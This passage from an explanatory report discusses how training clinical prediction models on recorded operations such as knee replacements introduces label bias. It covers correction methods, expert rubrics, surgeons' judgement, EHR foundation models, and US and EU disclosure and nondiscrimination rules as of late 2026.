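| True outcomes without treatment (the ideal) | 77% |

Adjusting only for treatment did not help here, and models that ignored treatment performed poorly even with perfect labels. The weighting step did not always help, though. Without it, the version with estimated error rates reached 72%.

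The researchers also added label errors to data from two real experiments, one on public health insurance in Oregon and one on job training. The correction worked well with accurate anchors but badly when it assumed that someone was certain to have the outcome. That assumption was wrong in the Oregon data, where the highest estimated risk was about 85%. A developer without the true outcomes could not have noticed the mistake.

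The method also assumes that label errors are equally common among all people with the same treatment. Guerdan and colleagues accept that this can be unreasonable and suggest combining their method with corrections for each group. The assumption is likely to be false for operations, because referral and insurance differ between patients.

### Limiting what the model can learn

A developer can also keep the biased label and remove features that carry the bias, since an extra feature can worsen predictions of the true outcome. It is hard to know which features to remove. Isley and colleagues instead ask experts which facts should count and give the model only those.

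They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions staff had scored from 4 to 20. With the staff's help, they listed 396 features, such as grades in particular subjects and the strength of recommendations, and used a language model to extract them from each application. One prediction model used the resulting set of values, called a *rubric embedding*. The comparison model used ordinary *text embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers that software produces to summarise a document. To create label bias, the researchers raised men's scores and lowered women's by up to 2.5 points on average, then trained both models on the altered scores.

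The ordinary embeddings predicted an applicant's gender almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and similar clues, the AUROC was still 0.81. The rubric's AUROC was 0.62. With the largest bias, the researchers' formula implies that rewriting a woman's application to look like a man's would raise the ordinary model's score by about 3.9 points. The same change had almost no effect on the rubric model's score.

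At the highest level of bias, the programme would have admitted almost no women if it had taken the top 20% by the ordinary model's scores. Selecting by the rubric model's scores gave a more balanced group with higher original scores. The rubric model was worse at predicting the altered scores but better at predicting the original ones.

The test favoured the rubric in two ways. First, it treated the staff's original scores as the truth, and the researchers had revised the rubric with the same staff until it captured what they looked for. Second, the bias in the test depended only on gender, which the rubric left out. When the researchers instead rewarded applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, the rubric model learned that bias because the rubric included degree subjects. The quality of the admitted group fell as the reward grew.

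A rubric for knee referrals might include walking distance, pain at night, stiffness and X-ray damage, but not the patient's insurer, address or doctor's choice of words. It would be harder to decide whether to include past treatment, like past specialist visits. If surgeons give too little weight to pain when an X-ray looks mild, the model will too, because the rubric includes both features. The model's scores would also still be too low for most people in need.

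### Whom would each option refer?

Suppose four people have arthritis in one knee. Maria has severe pain and severe X-ray damage, but she lives far from a surgeon and nobody has referred her. Joan has equally severe pain but little damage on X-ray. Peter has mild pain and severe damage, and he has had a knee replacement. Sam's knee is as bad as Maria's and he lives near a hospital, but he declined surgery after a full discussion.

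The table gives plausible answers for an area where surgeons rely heavily on X-rays. The first five rows show whether each person counts as in need. The last two show scores from models still trained on operations.

| Option | Maria | Joan | Peter, before surgery | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded operation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Written criteria (severe pain and damage) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
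| Expert panel | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes |
| Reported pain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expected benefit | Probably | Unknown | Probably little | Probably |
| Scores divided by one propensity | Lower than Sam's | Low | High | High |
| Scores from pain and X-ray only | Same as Sam's | Low | High | High |

Maria gains from most of the alternatives. People who live far away seldom have surgery, so a model that includes distance gives them lower scores. Dividing every score by the same propensity does not help Maria catch up with Sam, but removing distance from the model gives them equal scores.

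The options differ most for Joan. She would be referred under a label based on pain, but not under the written criteria or either model trained on operations. It is unclear whether she would be referred based on expected benefit, because so few people like her have had the operation. If Black patients are more often in Joan's position, as the study of American knee patients suggests, the choice among these options also affects how many of them see a surgeon.

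None of the new labels reflects Sam's refusal. A developer could record it separately using notes, as Fennig and colleagues did, so that his doctor knows he declined and can ask again if his knee gets worse. Changing his label to 0 would make him look like someone with a healthy knee.

Before choosing a label, a developer can find out how many real patients are in Joan's position. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one plausible label and testing it against others. The developer can also train a model on each label, as Schoeffer and colleagues did, and count the patients whose referral depends on the label. If there are many, the clinic must define need before it can say how accurate any model is.

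## When is a recorded procedure the right target, and who must justify the choice?

A recorded procedure is the right target when a hospital wants to predict how many knee replacements it will perform next year. The hospital has to book operating theatres, hire nurses and order artificial joints only for the patients who will have the operation, so it does not have to define need or count the patients who would benefit but won't have it.

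In the earlier example, surgeons operate on 140 of the 200 people who need surgery in group A and 70 of the 200 in group B. A theatre manager needs a model that predicts these 210 operations, because booking time for all 400 people who need surgery would leave nearly half of it unused. Insurance and referral habits are useful features for this model because they affect how many operations take place.

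The label still has to count operations correctly. A budget based only on inpatient codes would have missed about a quarter of Medicare's knee replacements in 2018. A forecast based on past use can also fail when access changes, for example when an insurer starts to require prior authorization.

Planners can also misuse an accurate forecast. If the hospital builds only enough theatres for 210 operations, 190 people in need will go without, and the next year's records will again show about 210. A hospital deciding whether to expand therefore also has to estimate need, perhaps from a survey like the one in Ontario.

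### When nearly everyone has the operation

A procedure label can also come close to measuring need if almost everyone with a condition has surgery, as is probably the case for hip fracture. Most people with a broken hip can't walk, so they reach a hospital without waiting for a referral. An X-ray usually shows the fracture, and surgeons in wealthy countries usually operate within days.

Suppose 95% of people who need hip fracture surgery in group A get it, and 90% in group B. A score of 0.3 would then mean a 32% chance of needing surgery in group A and 33% in group B. With the earlier rates of 70% and 35%, the same score meant a 43% chance in group A and 86% in group B.

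A hospital records the fracture separately from the operation, so it can test whether its own figures are this high. It can count the X-ray-confirmed fractures in each group and check how many led to surgery. Some of the patients without an operation will have been too ill to benefit from one, so their labels of 0 are correct. A hospital can't make the same count for knee replacement, because an X-ray can't show who would benefit.

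Patient groups with equal rates of surgery can still wait different lengths of time for it. *Addressing racial disparities in surgical care with machine learning* (Halamka, Bydon and colleagues, 2022) cites research on racial disparity in how long hip fracture patients wait for surgery. A label that counts only operations within a day of arrival would be affected by these delays, while one that allows a month would mostly avoid the problem.

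If nearly every patient with a hip fracture needs surgery, a model that predicts who needs it adds little to the X-ray. A record of the surgery is more useful as a label for predicting who will break a hip, so that doctors can treat weak bones or help prevent falls.

### Operations as trial outcomes

A recorded operation was a suitable outcome in the randomised trials of the arthritis video and the Cincinnati alerts because those trials tested whether the intervention changed who had surgery.

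Other trials use an operation as a sign that a disease has worsened. Suppose researchers test a drug that is meant to slow knee arthritis. Let n₁ be the share of patients who come to need a new knee with the drug, and n₀ the share without it. If nobody has unnecessary surgery and treatment propensity is s in both arms of the trial, the ratio of recorded operations is

(n₁ × s)/(n₀ × s) = n₁/n₀

In a randomized trial, the propensity for patients in need to have surgery cancels out when the two arms are compared. If the drug reduces need from 20% to 15%, and half of the people in need have surgery, the records will show operations in 10% of patients without the drug and 7.5% of patients with it. Need and recorded operations both fall by a quarter. This works because random assignment makes people with poor access about equally common in the two arms, whereas they are not equally common in groups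 A and B.

The drug reduces need by 5 percentage points but operations by only 2.5, so the records understate the absolute benefit. The propensity also cancels only if the drug doesn't affect it. A drug that relieved pain without protecting the joint could lead patients to postpone surgery, and the trial would then overstate how well the drug slows the disease.

### Do surgeons know more than the criteria?

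A developer who wants to predict need could still defend a procedure label by arguing that surgeons' decisions reflect knowledge that no written criterion captures. Some evidence supports this. The emergency doctors Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied had information the model lacked. In Spain, nearly half of the patients whose knee replacements were inappropriate under the panel criteria improved meaningfully.

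However, surgeons may also respond to things that have little to do with need. Binkley, Kemp and Scully (2022), in *Should We Rely on AI to Help Avoid Bias in Patient Selection*, discuss the "eyeball test", a surgeon's personal impression of how frail a patient is. They imagine two women with equally severe lung disease. One is White and was driven to the appointment. The other is Black, took public transport and then walked several blocks, and may look frailer when she arrives.

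Binkley and colleagues also cite studies in which surgeons judged similar illnesses more severe in Black patients than in White patients. They add that hospitals track surgeons' death and complication rates, which gives surgeons a reason to turn down risky patients. Their article is about major cancer and heart surgery, so these concerns may matter less for knee replacement, where fewer patients die.

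Surgeons' expertise can justify the label only if a surgeon has seen the patient. People who were never referred are also labeled 0, even though no surgeon made a decision about them. Surgeons must also make similar decisions about similar patients. The Chicago surgeons' recommendation rates differed threefold, so their recommendations can't all have been a reliable guide to need.

The surgeon's extra knowledge must also help to predict who will benefit. A developer can partly test this by comparing patients who had surgery against the criteria's advice with other surgical patients. If the surgeons had seen something important that the criteria missed, the two groups should have done about as well as each other. In Spain, the patients who had surgery against the criteria's advice improved less, though they also started with less pain.

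Even if surgeons' judgement is excellent, a model may be unable to learn it. Suppose ten patients have identical records, and a surgeon correctly chooses four of them after watching them walk. A model trained on those decisions would give all ten a score of 0.4. Doctors' notes may contain some of what the surgeon saw, but they can also reveal a patient's race. Surgeons' expertise is therefore a better reason to let more patients see a surgeon than to train a model on surgeons' decisions.

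### Could AI make the selection fairer?

Binkley and colleagues propose that AI should share the decision with the surgeon. They argue that software could estimate a patient's risk from medical records instead of appearance, and would have no reputation to protect. It could also track the patients surgeons turn down, so that a hospital could notice a biased pattern.

Binkley and colleagues want the software to predict complications and deaths. Their proposal depends on not using the recorded procedure as the label, because that would carry over any bias in surgeons' choices. However, complications and deaths are selective labels, known only for patients who had surgery.

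Black patients have higher death rates after major heart and cancer surgery. As with predictions of benefit, a model could attribute the effects of weaker hospitals to the patients. Binkley and colleagues therefore say that models should account for factors such as how many operations the hospital and surgeon perform.

Researchers disagree about how much the hospital matters. Halamka and colleagues describe an analysis of national claims in which hospital quality explained up to 35% of the gap in deaths between Black and White patients after coronary bypass surgery. In another analysis, which covered general surgery, the gap in outcomes disappeared when researchers compared patients who were equally ill before surgery. The second result suggests that some Black patients are at higher risk because they reached surgery later. A model that predicts a high risk for them would be accurate, and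 adjusting for the hospital would not lower the predicted risk.

There is little evidence that such software makes selection fairer, and Binkley and colleagues do not report a test of it. Ahmed (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, describes a study of four models that predicted hospital readmission after bowel cancer surgery, using data from 112,077 patients. Error rates differed between racial groups in every model. But on a common screening test, which compares how often each group receives a favourable prediction, the models passed for Black patients relative to White patients and failed only for people whose race the database listed as "Other".

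Ahmed also cites a review of 103 studies of machine learning in the care of surgical patients, only 14 of which tested their models at several outside centres. Few AI tools for preventing surgical complications are in routine use, and there is little direct evidence of harm from biased ones.

Recording which patients surgeons turn down is the most practical part of the proposal, and it does not require a prediction model. The record would help distinguish these patients from those who never saw a surgeon. Hospitals can also reduce unequal treatment in other ways. Binkley and colleagues note that feedback on treatment rates by race, together with nurses who guide patients through care, has reduced racial disparities in early lung cancer treatment.

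### Models that forecast the whole record

Some newer models learn to predict each next entry in a patient's record, including procedures, instead of a single label. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes how they usually work. Software converts the record into a sequence of codes called *tokens*. Demographic tokens come first, followed by measurements, laboratory tests, medicines and procedures in the order they occurred. The model trains by predicting the next token, much as a language model predicts the next word.

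To make a forecast, the model takes the record so far and generates several possible continuations. If a knee replacement appears in 3 out of 20, the estimated chance is 15%. The quantity it estimates is

P(T_O < T_E)

where T_O is the point in the sequence at which the operation's token first appears, and T_E is the point at which the sequence ends. This is the chance that the operation will enter the record, so it combines need with access and coding, just as the score p did in the earlier equation. The developer has only postponed the choice of label until someone decides which token to look for.

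*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) tests one such model, Comet, on 10,000 office visits, 10,000 emergency visits and 10,000 hospital admissions, all chosen at random. The researchers gave Comet each patient's history up to the start of the visit, along with the visit's header. Comet then generated the visit's diagnoses, medicines, laboratory tests and procedures 20 times. The researchers compared its predictions with those of a simpler method that assumed the patient's past events would happen again.

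Comet identified more of the events that occurred, and a larger share of its predictions were correct. It also predicted events the patient had not had before. Larger versions of the model did better.

These results show that Comet can predict what a visit will add to the record, but they reveal less about surgery. The researchers pooled all the procedures, so common ones had the most influence on the result. The simpler method also can't predict a first knee replacement, because it only repeats procedures the patient has already had. And because Comet received the header, the test covered only people who had reached a doctor or hospital.

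Making such a model larger should bring its forecasts closer to recorded surgery rates, but those rates can differ greatly from the need for surgery. The demographic tokens could also lower the scores of people with poor access, as group information did for group B. A hospital could still use these forecasts to plan beds and staff.

Forecasts from a few continuations are also imprecise. If an operation has a 1% chance of appearing in each continuation, it will be absent from all of them about 82% of the time when 20 are generated. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* tests ways to estimate these chances with less computation, but does not compare the forecasts with those from other prediction methods.

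### Who has to explain the label?

Researchers, hospitals and software companies have different responsibilities for explaining what a model predicts, and not all of them are legal duties.

| Rule or guideline | Who it applies to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI | Researchers who report or assess prediction models | Guidance |
| US nondiscrimination rule (Section 1557) | Hospitals, doctors and others who receive federal health funding | In force |
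| US rules on predictive tools in certified record software | Companies that make the software | In force until 28 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act's data requirements | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Adopted, but not yet applicable to AI in medical devices |

Researchers who follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting prediction models, define the outcome, explain why they chose it, and state whether they assessed it the same way across sociodemographic groups. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging whether a model's design could bias its results, also covers how researchers determined the outcome.

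To be useful, the report should discuss whether equally ill patients were equally likely to receive one of the procedure's codes. A procedure label can seem to meet these standards without that discussion, because a program searches every patient's record for the same codes. A checklist from Johns Hopkins University comes closer to addressing this. According to Halamka and colleagues, it includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

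Companies often leave out information that reporting guidelines request. Halamka and colleagues cite a study that compared the documentation of 12 models from Epic, a medical record software company, with 15 such guidelines. The median completion rate was 39%.

### The US nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health care. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to *patient care decision support tools*. These range from simple flowcharts to advanced AI, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. The rule covers any provider that receives Medicare payments (DLA Piper, 2024).

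The rule, which Krieg DeVault quotes, bans discrimination through these tools. It also requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

The duties to identify tools and reduce risk therefore depend on a model's inputs, not its label. Many surgical models would be covered because they use age. A model that used only insurance and distance from the hospital might not be, even if its label were badly biased. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would have no specific duty under this rule to look for the bias.

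According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the rule does not cover software unrelated to clinical decisions, such as staffing tools. It would therefore not cover a model that forecasts next year's knee replacements if a hospital used the forecast only to hire nurses. It would probably cover the same model if a clinic used its scores to decide which patients should see a surgeon first.

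In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the rule that concerned gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, which do not include the section on decision support tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. Providers had to meet their duties on these tools by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology reported that policy changes and a reorganisation had made future enforcement less certain. Manatt notes that the rule does not specify how providers should identify or reduce the risks.

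### The end of an American disclosure rule

Since January 2025, makers of certified medical record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built the tool and paid for it, its intended use, the data used to train it and how the developer tested it. A hospital could use this information to ask whether a "surgical candidacy" score came from records of who had surgery. The companies also had to manage the tools' risks.

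The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, withdrew both requirements in a final rule in October 2026. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old requirements still apply in early December. ONC's proposed *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* rule would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final version removes only 14 (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*), but it still ends the disclosure requirement for AI tools.

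Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely read the information while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that the information was mainly useful to the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety.

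That objection is especially strong for procedure labels, because a doctor is unlikely to ask during an appointment what a label of 0 meant in the training data, while a purchasing committee has time to. The remaining rules are also only a partial substitute, because many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and the duty to look for discrimination depends on a model's inputs.

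### The EU AI Act

Ahmed notes that the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies many health-care AI systems as high-risk, including software that counts as a medical device. Developers of such systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A developer who used operations to predict need would therefore have to write down the assumption that operations measure need, which makes this requirement more relevant to procedure labels than the American rules are.

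Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that the law does not specify how developers should look for bias in practice. Ahmed adds that the law sets no standard for auditing the fairness of surgical models.

The Act also requires representative data, but a database can include every patient and still have a biased label.

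### What a hospital can ask for

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the disclosures they want into their contracts with software companies. For a model trained on operations, the contract could require the company to disclose the exact procedure codes, the databases searched, the period in which an operation had to appear, and how it labelled people who refused surgery, were still waiting or had an operation elsewhere. The company should already know most of this because it had to make these choices to build the model. A hospital could also ask the company to compare the scores with a measure of illness that does not depend on treatment, but the company may have to collect new data to do so.
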